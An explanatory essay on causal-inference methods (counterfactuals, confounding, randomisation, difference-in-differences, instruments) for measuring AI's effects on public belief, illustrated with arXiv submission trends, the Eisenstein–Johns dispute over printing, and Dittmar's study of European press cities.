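# How to measure an AI system's effects on public knowledge and belief

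## The problem of telling what a technology did to what people believe

An AI system affects public knowledge and belief when people come to know, believe or say something that they would not have without it. Most research on these effects concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and the chatbots and search summaries that companies have built on them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists study these effects and often disagree about how large an effect is or whether there is one, and much of their disagreement is about method. Public beliefs change for many reasons at once, so a researcher has to show that the AI system caused a change, rather than something else that happened at the same time.

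Scientific papers make a good first example because they are easier to count than beliefs. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post their papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the monthly number roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. Boboris wrote that AI tools were "helping drive" the increase, and on October 1 the archive began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month. Gault (2026) reported the limit for the news site 404 Media under a headline that blamed "AI slop", a term for careless machine-made text. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

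To say how much of the rise AI caused, one would need to know how many papers scientists would have submitted in September 2026 without the tools, and nobody can observe that number. It is usually estimated from the earlier trend, and the answer depends on which trend one picks. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who analysed the archive's records, found that monthly submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades. Two more years at 9% would have taken the count from 20,569 to about 24,400, some 16,000 below the actual figure. Between January 2022 and November 2025, however, submissions grew by 15.3% a year. At that rate the count would have reached about 27,300, which reduces the gap to 13,000. Contaldi traced the faster growth entirely to computer science, where research about AI was booming; submissions in all other fields kept growing at 8.1% a year. Research about AI had therefore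 been raising the count for some years before anyone could detect an effect from the use of AI to produce papers.

### Effects and counterfactuals

A technology's effect is the difference between what happened to people or places and what would have happened to them without it. The second quantity, called the counterfactual, is missing because it can't be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out this idea for a single person. Suppose a person rates how safe a vaccine is on a scale from 0 to 100. Y₁ is the rating they would give after asking a chatbot about the vaccine, and Y₀ is the rating they would give at the same moment if they had read a leaflet instead. The effect of the chatbot compared with the leaflet is Y₁ − Y₀. The comparison is part of the definition because Holland held that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause. The same chat might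 have a much larger effect compared with no information at all.

The person either asks the chatbot or reads the leaflet, so a researcher sees only one of the two ratings. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A strong assumption sometimes gets round it. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on can assume it would otherwise have stayed off, because lamps rarely change on their own. Opinions do change on their own, so if the researcher asks for a rating before the chat and again a week later, that week's news, conversation and second thoughts may also have changed it. The problem is worse for a whole society, because there is no 2026 without chatbots to compare with.

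A before-and-after comparison uses the past as a stand-in for what would have happened without the technology, and it is often a poor one. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The share of computer science papers that used one five-section template rose from 25% to 55%. The rise was well under way before chatbots arrived and continued much as before, but a comparison limited to the last few years could attribute it to them. In the health and life sciences, papers became more alike at a faster rate after 2022, which fits the fear that language models narrow the range of research, but much of the similarity came from boilerplate about licences, disclosures and contributors' roles, which biomedical publishing had been standardising in the same years. After Bekkerman and colleagues filtered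 out 105 stock phrases, the trends in the two fields were much closer to the steady trends in mathematics and physics.

### Confounding, self-selection and reverse causation

Another method is to compare people who use AI with people who do not, at the same date. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, did this in a 2026 poll of 2,480 adults. It found that frequent users of AI or social media for health information were more likely to endorse myths about vaccines, including the claim that vaccines cause autism (AInauten, *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds*, 2026). Chatbots may have misled these people, but the poll could have produced the same figures even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

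A confounder influences both who is exposed and the outcome, so it can mimic an effect. In the same poll, people without a trusted health care provider were also more likely to endorse the myths. They also have more reason than most to consult a chatbot. In the polling behind The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), roughly two in ten users gave reasons such as having felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. If bad experiences with doctors lead people both to chatbots and to vaccine myths, chatbot use and belief in the myths will be correlated whatever the chatbots say. The correlation held after KFF accounted for age, education, race and party, as AInauten noted, but none of those factors measures trust in doctors.

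Confounding can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, give an invented example in which aspirin halves the risk of death. Patients who take it still die 1.5 times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to the people with the highest risk of heart disease. A doctor who relied only on this comparison of death rates would withhold an effective drug.

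Most people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so users may have differed from non-users before they started, a problem called self-selection. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, ran a text detector over abstracts to find scientists who had begun to write with a language model. They compared these scientists' output, before and after that point, with the output of similar scientists who showed no such signs. On arXiv, adoption was associated with a 36.2% rise in papers. But a scientist with three finished experiments and a deadline has more reason to try ChatGPT than one with nothing to report, and would probably have posted more papers in the following months anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues named self-selection as a limitation and wrote that they had not identified a causal effect.

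In reverse causation, the outcome causes the exposure. Someone who already thinks the measles vaccine is dangerous may turn to a chatbot because their family doctor won't agree. A pollster would then record a frequent chatbot user who holds a false belief, even though the belief came before the chatbot use.

The way a study measures exposure can produce the same mistake. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that the study of scientists dated each author's adoption by the first abstract that the detector flagged. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, the chance is 10% for an author who posts one paper and 41% for an author who posts five. The rule therefore tends to pick busy months as the adoption date.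 The month before, which by definition contains no flag, tends to be slow, so output in later months looks higher by comparison. Renault and colleagues checked this with a placebo test, running the same analysis where no effect should exist. They flagged every abstract that contained an everyday word ("data", "paper" or "find") and got an average effect of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 using their copy of the detector.

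Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied with designs that avoid the fault. In one, they classified authors by their 2023 abstracts and found that those authors' output was 17.3% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. A more cautious comparison, with a control group that included future adopters, gave a rise of about 7%. The timing rule evidently does not explain the whole pattern, but self-selection still might. Kusumegi and colleagues repeated that they were not claiming any of these figures as a causal effect.

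### Random assignment and the play of chance

With random assignment, the people in a study don't choose whether to use the technology. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 adults and flips a coin for each. Those who get heads ask a chatbot about vaccines, and those who get tails read a leaflet. People who distrust doctors will end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so will people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. Hernán and Robins explain why this works by supposing that research assistants mixed up the groups and gave each the other's treatment. The researcher should still expect the same result.

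The average rating in the chatbot group then estimates the average Y₁ for everybody in the study, the average in the leaflet group estimates the average Y₀, and the difference between them estimates the average effect. Holland called this the statistical solution. It doesn't reveal the effect on any one person, which can matter because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In an example from Hernán and Robins, heart transplants given to twenty patients would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died, so the average effect is zero. A chatbot that pushed half its users towards a belief and half away from it could also have an average effect of zero, and so appear harmless.

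Chance can still put more sceptics in one group than in the other, so researchers report how easily chance could explain a result. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. For example, arXiv's yearly growth from 1997 to 2022 averaged 10.0% with a standard deviation of 5.0%, so growth of 30.0% in 2026 was four standard deviations above the average. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the study with fresh samples, and it shrinks as the samples grow. A difference between groups is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero.

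A statistically significant result can still come from a bad comparison. Renault and colleagues ran a thousand simulations of 100,000 authors on whom language models had no effect. The standard test showed a positive effect in 4.9% of simulations when they assigned adoption dates at random, which is about the expected rate, but in 99.8% when they dated adoption by each author's first flagged paper.

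### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to some sciences or countries and not others. Some studies instead use an instrument, something that changes exposure to the technology and that researchers must assume affects the outcome in no other way. Another common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and the effect of anything that changed both equally.

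Contaldi applied it to the arXiv record. In late 2025 several companies released agentic models, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and within a few months submissions outside computer science rose sharply. Contaldi used computer science as the comparison group because its growth came mainly from its own research boom. The four percentages below give the growth in papers from January to September over the same months a year earlier.

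| | 2025 | 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside computer science | 10.4% | 27.6% | +17.2 |
| Computer science | 23.9% | 33.0% | +9.1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +8.1 |

Contaldi reports 8.2 points; the small difference is due to rounding. Reading this as an effect of AI tools requires assuming that, without the tools, growth in both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is called the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly because it concerns a counterfactual. There is some reason to doubt it here. Papers on language processing, one of the fields at the centre of the AI boom, ran 21% below their own earlier trend after November 2025, so parts of computer science may have been slowing for reasons unrelated to the tools. Computer scientists also use AI tools, which makes them a poor unexposed group. If the tools also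 raised their output, the subtraction removes part of the effect.

A closer comparison, between theoretical and experimental particle physicists, gives a larger number. The two groups share conferences and funding, but only the theorists can do nearly all their work at a desk. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%, a difference-in-differences of 20.5 points. The experimental group is small and its figures are noisy, and on another of Contaldi's measures the two groups look alike. Contaldi also acknowledges that an unrelated change in the more formal fields in early 2026 would produce the same pattern, though he knows of no such change. Agentic tools probably caused a good part of the jump in 2026, especially in mathematics, where submissions doubled within a year, but the evidence does not support crediting AI tools with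 the whole doubling since 2024.

### How AI reaches belief, and who is left to compare

Scientists' output is a narrow outcome, and AI can affect what the wider public believes in several ways. One is by answering questions. Another KFF poll found that 29% of American adults turn to chatbots for health information at least monthly, and surveys cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that 7% of news consumers worldwide, and 15% of those under 25, use them for news weekly. AI can also persuade people. Experiments cited in the same paper found that conversations with AI can shift political attitudes, and that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

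People can also be exposed to AI indirectly, because it writes some of what they read. Bekkerman and colleagues identified 796 words, including "underscore", whose use in scientific papers surged after 2022, and people can read those papers without ever using a chatbot. Finally, AI can draw readers and contributors away from older sources. Someone who reads an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, may not go on to the encyclopaedia or newspaper below it, and a site that loses readers may also lose the volunteers or income that kept it accurate. A study of chatbot conversations alone would miss both of these indirect effects.

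More than a billion people now use AI, so it is hard to find a comparison group that hasn't been exposed to it. Participants assigned to go without a chatbot may use one at home. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised language models affect people over time, had to rerun its analysis to account for participants' outside use of chatbots; the main results held. Even people who avoid chatbots read text that AI helped to write and talk to friends who use it. This shared exposure usually narrows the gap between the groups, which makes the estimated effect too small. As non-users become rarer, they are also likely to differ more from everyone else, which brings back the problem of self-selection.

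Printing is the natural precedent because, like AI, it made text far cheaper to produce, and because it reached some towns decades before others, which lets researchers compare towns that had it with towns that did not yet. Its effects have had more than five centuries to appear, and historians and economists have long argued over how to separate them from everything else that happened in the same years.

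## The historians' dispute over what printing caused

By 1500, half a century after Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, every major city in Europe had at least one print shop. Over the next two centuries, Martin Luther's followers broke with the Catholic Church, and astronomers came to accept that the Earth moves round the Sun. Historians had long assumed that printing contributed to both changes, but few had asked how. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, Eisenstein (1979) recalled that when she took up the question in the 1960s, she could not find a book, or even a long article, that surveyed the consequences of the change from handwritten to printed texts.

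### Eisenstein's case for a printing revolution

Eisenstein used "the printing press" as shorthand for a group of techniques, including metal type and oil-based ink as well as Gutenberg's machine. Her starting point was the opening of print shops in many European towns within about two decades. Her title called printing "an agent" of change, and she dismissed as absurd the idea of reducing the period's other developments to nothing but a change in communications. She wrote mainly about people in parts of Western Europe who already read Latin, so she compared scholars who used manuscripts with scholars who used printed books. She thought printing also encouraged more people to learn to read, but that was not her main subject.

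Eisenstein had set out the main steps of the argument in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), an article she later reworked for the book. The argument begins with the number of copies. A professional copyist needed almost a year to produce two books, while a typical early printed edition had between 200 and 1,000 copies. By her figures, 268 printers in Venice produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, or about 370 a year each. A print shop employed several people, so the gain in output per worker was smaller, but still very large. Scholars who once had to travel between libraries could now keep many books in one room and compare them, and they found that the books contradicted each other. For example, printers reproduced second-century and twelfth-century maps, many of them less accurate than sailors' hand-drawn charts. Eisenstein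 suggested that these conflicting maps encouraged readers to work out which ones were right.

Printing also made copies more alike, which she called standardisation. Readers in different cities could study the same diagram or discuss the same passage. An author who found a mistake could publish a list of corrections, which helps only if most copies contain the same mistake in the same place.

Eisenstein considered preservation, or "fixity", possibly the most important effect of printing. Copyists introduced new errors each time they copied a text, and manuscripts were lost to damp, fire and theft. A printed work with thousands of copies in dozens of cities is very hard to lose. In 1417 the Italian scholar Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of *On the Nature of Things*, a Roman poem about atoms. That manuscript has since disappeared, but a copy of it survived. A printer issued the poem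 in 1473, and thirty more editions followed before 1600.

She used these effects to explain three large changes. Several revivals of ancient learning in Europe had faded before the Renaissance. In her account, the Renaissance lasted because printers had issued Greek texts, grammars and translations just before war disrupted Italy, and knowledge of Greek never died out in the West again.

Printing affected the Reformation partly through publicity. *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* quotes the historian A. G. Dickens's estimate that Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 sold well over 300,000 copies. Eisenstein also pointed to the fixity of print. Earlier generations had condemned heresies and later blurred or forgotten the dividing lines, she argued, but the split was much harder to undo once both sides had printed their positions.

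Science was the hardest of the three to explain. The historian Thomas Kuhn had pointed out that astronomers obtained no important new data until half a century after Copernicus died in 1543, so new observations cannot account for his theory that the planets circle the Sun. Eisenstein replied that Copernicus lived through the decades when printing transformed the data available to any reader. Later astronomers could correct their predecessors' published tables instead of spending much of their effort recovering lost work, as earlier astronomers had.

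Two French historians, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, had already argued that printing did not speed up the acceptance of new theories. They noted that Copernicus's book of 1543 had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein answered that Erasmus Reinhold's astronomical tables, published in 1551 and widely used, were based on the book. Counting only editions of the original would miss this influence.

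Most of this evidence consists of a plausible mechanism and a sequence of events, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the presses. The closest thing to a comparison group in the 1968 article is from S. H. Steinberg, a historian of printing, who studied small European languages, including Cornish, Estonian, Finnish and Basque. A language usually went on to have a literature if somebody printed a few primers, catechisms or Bibles in it during the sixteenth century, and otherwise tended to survive only as a spoken dialect. The comparison is a good idea, but it is confounded because a language whose speakers had a church or ruler willing to pay for a catechism probably had better prospects anyway. Eisenstein acknowledged in a footnote that other factors may have been at work in other cases.

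### Johns and the unreliable book

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, challenged the idea of fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), which deals mostly with seventeenth-century England. He argued that printed books became reliable only through the efforts of printers, booksellers, governments and scholars over several generations. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes him as saying that "it is not printing per se that possesses preservative power".

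Much of Johns's evidence concerns what happened to a text between author and reader. He explains in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, a short piece written to accompany the book, that early printers were craftsmen who felt free to interpret an author's words. An author who wanted control had to supervise the printing in person. Other printers copied successful books without permission, and by about 1525 they were producing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. People of the time also counted abridgement, translation, plagiarism and libel as piracy, according to *Printing practice done by the book*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. A buyer often could not easily tell whether a book contained what its author had written.

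Both historians used Tycho Brahe as an example. He was a Danish astronomer whose observations were among the best of the sixteenth century. Tycho had a press at his castle and delivered copies by hand to noblemen and universities, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*. Johns thought the books were reliable because Tycho controlled every step from writing to delivery, which very few authors could do.

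Everyone else depended on institutions. Johns notes that printers supported government regulation of books for about 250 years because it kept their trade stable. When England stopped licensing publications in 1695, the protests were so strong that the authorities replaced licensing with a new legal device, copyright. *the royal society and the profession of knowledge* reproduces a passage in which Johns describes how writers could band together to license books, or start a learned journal whose rules limited what printers and booksellers could do to a text. The Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660, did both.

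Eisenstein and Johns draw different lessons from the same misprint. In 1631 the English king's printer left "not" out of the commandment against adultery and had to pay a fine. Eisenstein cites this "wicked Bible" as a kind of mistake no scribe could have made, because a scribe's slip affected only one copy. Johns is more interested in what the authorities did next. The archbishop of Canterbury also made the printer publish three texts in ancient Greek, to start a scholarly programme that eventually became Oxford University Press.

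"Fixity" covers several outcomes, and Johns's evidence bears on some more than others. Careless, unauthorised copies made it harder to know what an author had written and to trust a book, but they also made the text less likely to disappear. The ninety-to-one figure for Luther's Bible suggests that the text spread very widely but with less accuracy.

### What each side conceded in 2002

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published an exchange between the two, with an introduction by Anthony Grafton, a historian of Renaissance scholarship. Williams reports that Grafton wrote that nobody had done more than Eisenstein to shape the history of books as a field. He had been harder on her in an earlier review of her book. According to *Grafton 1980*, Whiki's reading notes on that review, he objected that she had worked from other historians' studies without going to the archives,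 and that she underestimated how far texts could circulate in stable form before printing. If manuscripts were more stable than she thought, printing made less difference.

Eisenstein (2002), in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, granted that the printing revolution she had called unacknowledged in 1979 had since been acknowledged. She found Johns's book impressive in many respects and thought they agreed more than some reviewers had suggested. Her main complaint was that Johns had conflated the spread of print shops in the fifteenth century with the industrialisation of printing some four hundred years later, and so had overlooked the change she was describing.

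Johns (2002), in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, agreed that the beginning of print culture was among the "most important of all episodes in Western history". He described his 1998 book as a supplement to Elizabeth Eisenstein's and as something of a draft manifesto for a different way of understanding why print mattered. Kirkus Reviews noted that he had also accepted in that book that printing stabilised texts to some degree. But he argued that Eisenstein's approach had faults that could not easily be corrected from within. In his reading, she treated fixity and the other features of print culture as properties of printing itself and did not explain where they came from.

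Eisenstein ended the exchange with a brief reply, and neither historian gave up the main point. In a new essay for the 2005 edition of her shorter book on printing, she answered her critics and again argued that the arrival of printing had caused a communications revolution.

Historians could in principle settle the factual part of this dispute by counting. They could measure how much surviving copies of the same edition differ, do the same for manuscripts, and estimate what share of books on sale were unauthorised. Present evidence strongly supports Eisenstein's claim that the number of copies rose suddenly, and Johns has shown that reliability came much later and unevenly. But counting copies could not show whether Europe would have had a lasting Reformation without presses.

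### Forms, paper and the Ottoman presses

Peter Stallybrass, a literary scholar, defends the idea of a printing revolution but accepts that Eisenstein's version has problems. He thinks both sides paid too much attention to books. Printers print sheets of paper, and even in 1907, when Britain held its first census of production, books made up only 14% of the value of printed output. Some of the most important early sheets were indulgences, certificates of remission for sins that the Catholic Church sold. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 of them in 1454 and 1455. In 1499 and 1500, one printer produced 142,950 for the monastery of Montserrat in Spain. Each had blanks where a clerk wrote the buyer's name and the date, and within a few years the English government was using similar forms to collect a tax.

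In 1968 Eisenstein described indulgences and other small printing jobs as a neglected subject. Stallybrass concluded from them, more surprisingly, that printing led people to write more by hand. His argument hardly depends on whether every copy of a book was identical, and much of Johns's criticism therefore does not apply to it.

Another challenge to Eisenstein comes from the historian Paul Dover, who argues on History Unplugged Podcast's *Why the Information Revolution Would Happened in Europe* that Europe would have had an information revolution even without Gutenberg. In his view, most of the changes in institutions and ways of thinking came from a huge increase in handwritten documents, which cheap paper made possible. Eisenstein had considered a similar argument. She accepted that paper sped up correspondence and let more scholars do their own copying, but a professional scribe still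 needed most of a year to make two books. If Stallybrass is right, the presses caused some of the extra handwriting, so a historian who treated all of it as an independent cause would give printing too little credit. No one knows how much of it the presses caused, but they can't have caused the growth that came before Gutenberg.

Another test is to compare places where people had the same technology but used it differently. Eisenstein deliberately left out Asia, Eastern Europe and the Near East. According to Elwell's *Elizabeth Eisenstein's Printing Press*, she did recognise that people in another culture might have used the press very differently or suppressed it entirely. In the Ottoman Empire, a well-known case, Jewish printers worked in Constantinople by about 1500 and Armenian printers by the 1560s, but the first press to publish books in Ottoman Turkish opened there only in the 1720s.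 Its founder, Ibrahim Müteferrika, issued seventeen titles in his lifetime.

Presses had been in the city for more than two centuries, so their absence can't explain the delay. Historians have proposed religious objections, the interests of copyists, the difficulty of setting Arabic script in type and a lack of buyers. The case therefore shows that a press was not enough to produce a European kind of print culture, but not which other conditions mattered most. It also doesn't show that Europe would have changed in the same way without presses, because a press could cause change where the other conditions were present even if it had little effect where they were missing.

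### Whether the two explanations conflict

"Printing made knowledge more reliable" and "institutions made printing reliable" answer different questions, though they sound like rival explanations. To see why, suppose historians could measure the percentage of circulating copies that faithfully reproduced what the author wrote. The figures below are invented.

| | Without presses | With presses |
|---|---|---|
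| Weak institutions | 20% | 30% |
| Strong institutions | 25% | 80% |

Institutions here include licensing, copyright and learned societies. Without presses, the equivalent would be supervising copyists, as some medieval universities did.

In a society with strong institutions, presses raise the figure from 25% to 80%, a gain of 55 points. In a society with presses, strong institutions raise it from 30% to 80%, a gain of 50 points. A historian who credited printing with a large effect would be right, and so would one who credited institutions. The two gains add up to 105 points, but the total improvement, from 20% to 80%, is only 60, because most of it requires both causes and is counted in both gains. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the 60 points belongs to each cause.

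Eisenstein's and Johns's accounts still conflict on the top row of the table, which shows what presses do when institutions are weak. If printing has effects of its own, as Eisenstein often implied, the gain in that row should be large. Johns's evidence about piracy suggests it was small, at least for accuracy. Eisenstein's position is stronger on the survival of texts, since even a bad printer could save a poem from being lost.

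Historians also disagree about what to count as an effect of printing. Copyright, for example, arose because printers copied each other's books. A Europe without presses would not have had copyright law, so its benefits count as effects of printing when that Europe is the comparison. When the comparison is between countries that all had presses but had different laws, the same benefits count as effects of the law. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an author has to say which one they are using.

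### What a study of any new medium has to specify

The historians argued for decades partly because they meant different things by "printing". Gutenberg's invention, the spread of print shops by 1500 and the steam presses of the nineteenth century are three changes with different dates, and a historian who moves between them can make the revolution appear early, late or not at all. A study therefore has to define its treatment, meaning the exact change whose effect it tries to measure. "AI" is just as loose a word, since it can mean a model's release, a company's decision to put that model into its search engine, or one person's conversation with it.

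A study should also separate the effects of a device from the effects of the practices around it. Tycho and the printers who copied Luther's Bible used much the same equipment, but they differed in who checked the text and who controlled the copies. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources may affect beliefs differently from the same language model without those features, so a researcher who tests one of them should not attribute the result to the model alone.

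A technology's effect may depend on institutions, and researchers should report this when it does. Elwell notes that in Eisenstein's own account, printing hardened religious divisions and contributed to wars, but in science it helped scholars correct errors. Scholars had ways to settle a disagreement about a planet's position that churches did not have for a disagreement about salvation. If a chatbot improves people's knowledge of the news in an experiment, that result may likewise depend on newspapers that still pay reporters to gather the news, and it might not hold in a country that has lost them.

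Finally, a study must sample both successes and failures. Eisenstein built much of her case on works that scholars now regard as landmarks, and mostly left out books that were printed but never used. Johns tended to study failures. In a passage quoted in Whiki's *Johns 1998*, he recommends looking for moments when people disputed the principles that now seem essential to print. This is a good way to learn how trust in books developed, but it overstates the trouble a typical reader would have met. Neither method can show how often printing changed anything. That requires records of places where presses arrived and little happened, and of places that had no press. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar later assembled such records for European cities. For AI, the equivalent is to follow everyone who was offered a chatbot, including those who ignored it or used it without changing their opinion.

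## Presses, city growth and the Reformation: the statistical evidence

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) identified 205 European cities where printers set up a press between 1450 and 1500, and compared their later growth with that of cities that had none. Dittmar took populations, recorded once a century, from a data set covering every European city that reached 5,000 inhabitants before 1800. He used population instead of income because income figures survive for very few cities. Deaths outnumbered births in cities of this period, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who mostly went where trade was good. Other economists have since applied his main method to the spread of Protestantism, which is closer to a measure of belief. Critics have questioned whether the method works.

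### Cities with and without a press

Dittmar measured growth as the natural logarithm of a city's later population divided by its earlier one. A city that grew from 10,000 people to 12,000 therefore grew by ln(1.2), or 0.18 log points. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with a press grew by an average of 0.27 log points and cities without one by 0.07, with larger cities given more weight. The gap, 0.20 overall, varied widely between countries. It was 0.95 in England, where the comparison includes only two press cities, but 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, which together had 61 of the 135 press cities. In the Netherlands, press cities grew more slowly than the rest. Dittmar points to the wars between Catholics and Protestants there, and adds that these wars were not independent of printing, which had helped to spread the Reformation.

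Press cities also tended to be large. They made up 30% of the cities but had 58% of the urban population, and large cities usually grew more slowly. Dittmar therefore used ordinary regression to estimate the difference in growth between cities with and without a press that were alike in other recorded ways. He accounted for each city's size and country, whether it had a university or a port, whether it was a capital, and how well local institutions protected property. Across 495 cities, having a press by 1500 was associated with 0.19 log points of extra growth over the next century, with a standard error of 0.06. A city with a press would therefore end the century about 21% larger than a similar city that started at the same size without one.

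For the century from 1400 to 1500, the same regression gave an advantage of 0.07, which is not statistically significant. Dittmar treated this as a placebo test, since most of that century had passed before the presses came. The test offers limited reassurance because, with a standard error of 0.08, the data are compatible with anything from about −0.09 to 0.23, which includes the later estimate of 0.19. A second analysis used a form of difference-in-differences to follow the same 202 cities from 1300 to 1800. The advantage of press cities was 0.09 in the fifteenth century, 0.34 in the sixteenth, 0.13 in the seventeenth and 0.19 in the eighteenth. Only the sixteenth-century figure was statistically significant.

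### Distance from Mainz as an instrument

Printers looked for towns with steady demand and a wealthy backer, so they may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. A regression can adjust only for recorded differences, and nobody recorded a city's prospects. Dittmar needed a factor that affected which cities got a press but was unrelated to their prospects, so he used distance from Mainz.

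His reason was that casting movable type, which required an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, was a trade secret. The first known printed instructions appeared only in 1540. Almost all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get one than a similar city far away.

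To see how this helps, suppose (with invented numbers) that 40 of 100 cities near Mainz got a press, compared with 20 of 100 similar cities far from it, and that the near group grew by 30% on average and the far group by 25%. If distance affected growth only by affecting which cities got a press, then the 20 extra presses raised the near group's average growth by 5 percentage points. Each press must therefore have added 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25 points, on average, in the city that got it. The calculation compares the whole groups, including the cities that never had a press, so it isn't biased by printers picking the most promising cities within each group.

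Dittmar did the same with 410 cities and a continuous measure, the logarithm of distance. The calculation has two parts:

- **First stage:** the effect of distance on having a press, which was −0.06. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points.
- **Reduced form:** the effect of distance on growth from 1500 to 1600, which was −0.03. Doubling the distance went with about 2% less growth over the century.

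The effect of a press is the second number divided by the first, or −0.03 ÷ −0.06 = 0.5. Dittmar reports 0.58, and rounding explains the difference. For example, −0.034 ÷ −0.059 is 0.58, and those two numbers round to the published ones. By this estimate, a press made a city nearly 80% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been. The standard error is 0.29, so the 95% range is about 0.01 to 1.15, which corresponds to a city between 1% and more than 200% larger. The ordinary estimate of 0.19 is well inside that range.

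The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected a city's growth only through presses (the exclusion assumption). Like the parallel-trends assumption, this concerns a counterfactual, so nobody can check it directly. As indirect evidence, Dittmar reported that cities close to Mainz were not significantly larger in 1500 and were no more likely to have had a university in 1450. Distance also had no statistically significant association with growth in the century before 1500, but the estimate for that century (−0.05) was larger in magnitude than the estimate for the century after (−0.03). Only the later estimate is significant, because its standard error is a quarter of the size. The data therefore don't show that distance began to matter after Gutenberg.

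Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error. Frankfurt, which held some of Europe's main trade fairs, is less than 50 kilometres from Mainz, and both cities could trade along the Rhine. If two-thirds of the association between distance and growth came from such advantages, the estimate would fall from 0.58 to 0.19.

Dittmar considered why the instrument gives an effect three times as large as ordinary regression. His first explanation is that whether a city had a press is a crude measure of its print culture, and that cities near Mainz probably developed a richer one. This may well be true, but the first stage counts only whether a city had a press. If distance from Mainz also affected growth through the number or quality of a city's printers, the division assigns their whole effect to the presence of a press. He also considered whether cities near Mainz had more to gain from printing,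 as northern Italian cities may have had compared with southern ones. When he left out Italy, the estimate was still more than 0.67.

### Ports, migrants and knowledge

The growth advantage of cities with presses was concentrated in ports. Among the 45 ports that Dittmar followed from 1300, those with a press grew by 1.39 log points more in the sixteenth century than those without one. At that gap, a port with a press would have quadrupled in size if a comparable port without one had stayed the same. In the other 157 cities the advantage was 0.10 log points, with a standard error of 0.15, so it may have been zero. Only 16 ports had a press, so a few unusual cities could account for much of the result, although Dittmar found that it did not depend on London or the rest of England.

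He attributes the pattern to the commercial skills that readers learned from printed books, which were worth most where goods could travel cheaply by sea. From about 1480, printers produced hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which taught readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits. The first known example, printed in Treviso in 1478, was written for young men who wanted to go into trade. Printers do not seem to have favoured ports, since 36% of ports had a press by 1500, compared with 43% of other cities. That makes it less likely that printers simply followed the growth of sea trade, though they may still have chosen the ports with the best prospects.

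Dittmar also estimated how much of all European city growth was due to printing. Presses existed in 135 of the 495 cities (27%), so an effect of 0.19 in those cities accounts for about 0.05 of the average growth of 0.27, a share Dittmar gives as 18%. With the instrument's estimate of 0.58, the share rises to 68%. Both shares assume that presses did not reduce growth in cities without them, which is a strong assumption when populations grew by migration. Suppose two towns of 10,000 people would both have reached 12,000 by 1600, but a press in one of them attracted 1,000 migrants who would otherwise have moved to the other. The towns would end with 13,000 and 11,000 people. Comparing them would suggest that the press added 2,000 inhabitants, although it added only 1,000 to its own town and none to the two towns combined. Dittmar states the assumption in his footnotes and offers evidence for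 it in an appendix, but the 68% is much less secure than the finding that press cities grew faster.

None of these figures measures what anyone knew. Population is a reasonable sign of a city's prosperity, and useful knowledge is one possible cause of prosperity. But a press could also have increased the population by attracting papermakers, booksellers and students, without making the average resident better informed. If books caused the growth, cities that printed more of them per head should have grown faster. Dittmar found only a weak association among the 495 cities, and it disappeared in the smaller group. He suggests that pamphlets, price lists and other cheap items mattered more than books, but no catalogue records how many of these each city printed.

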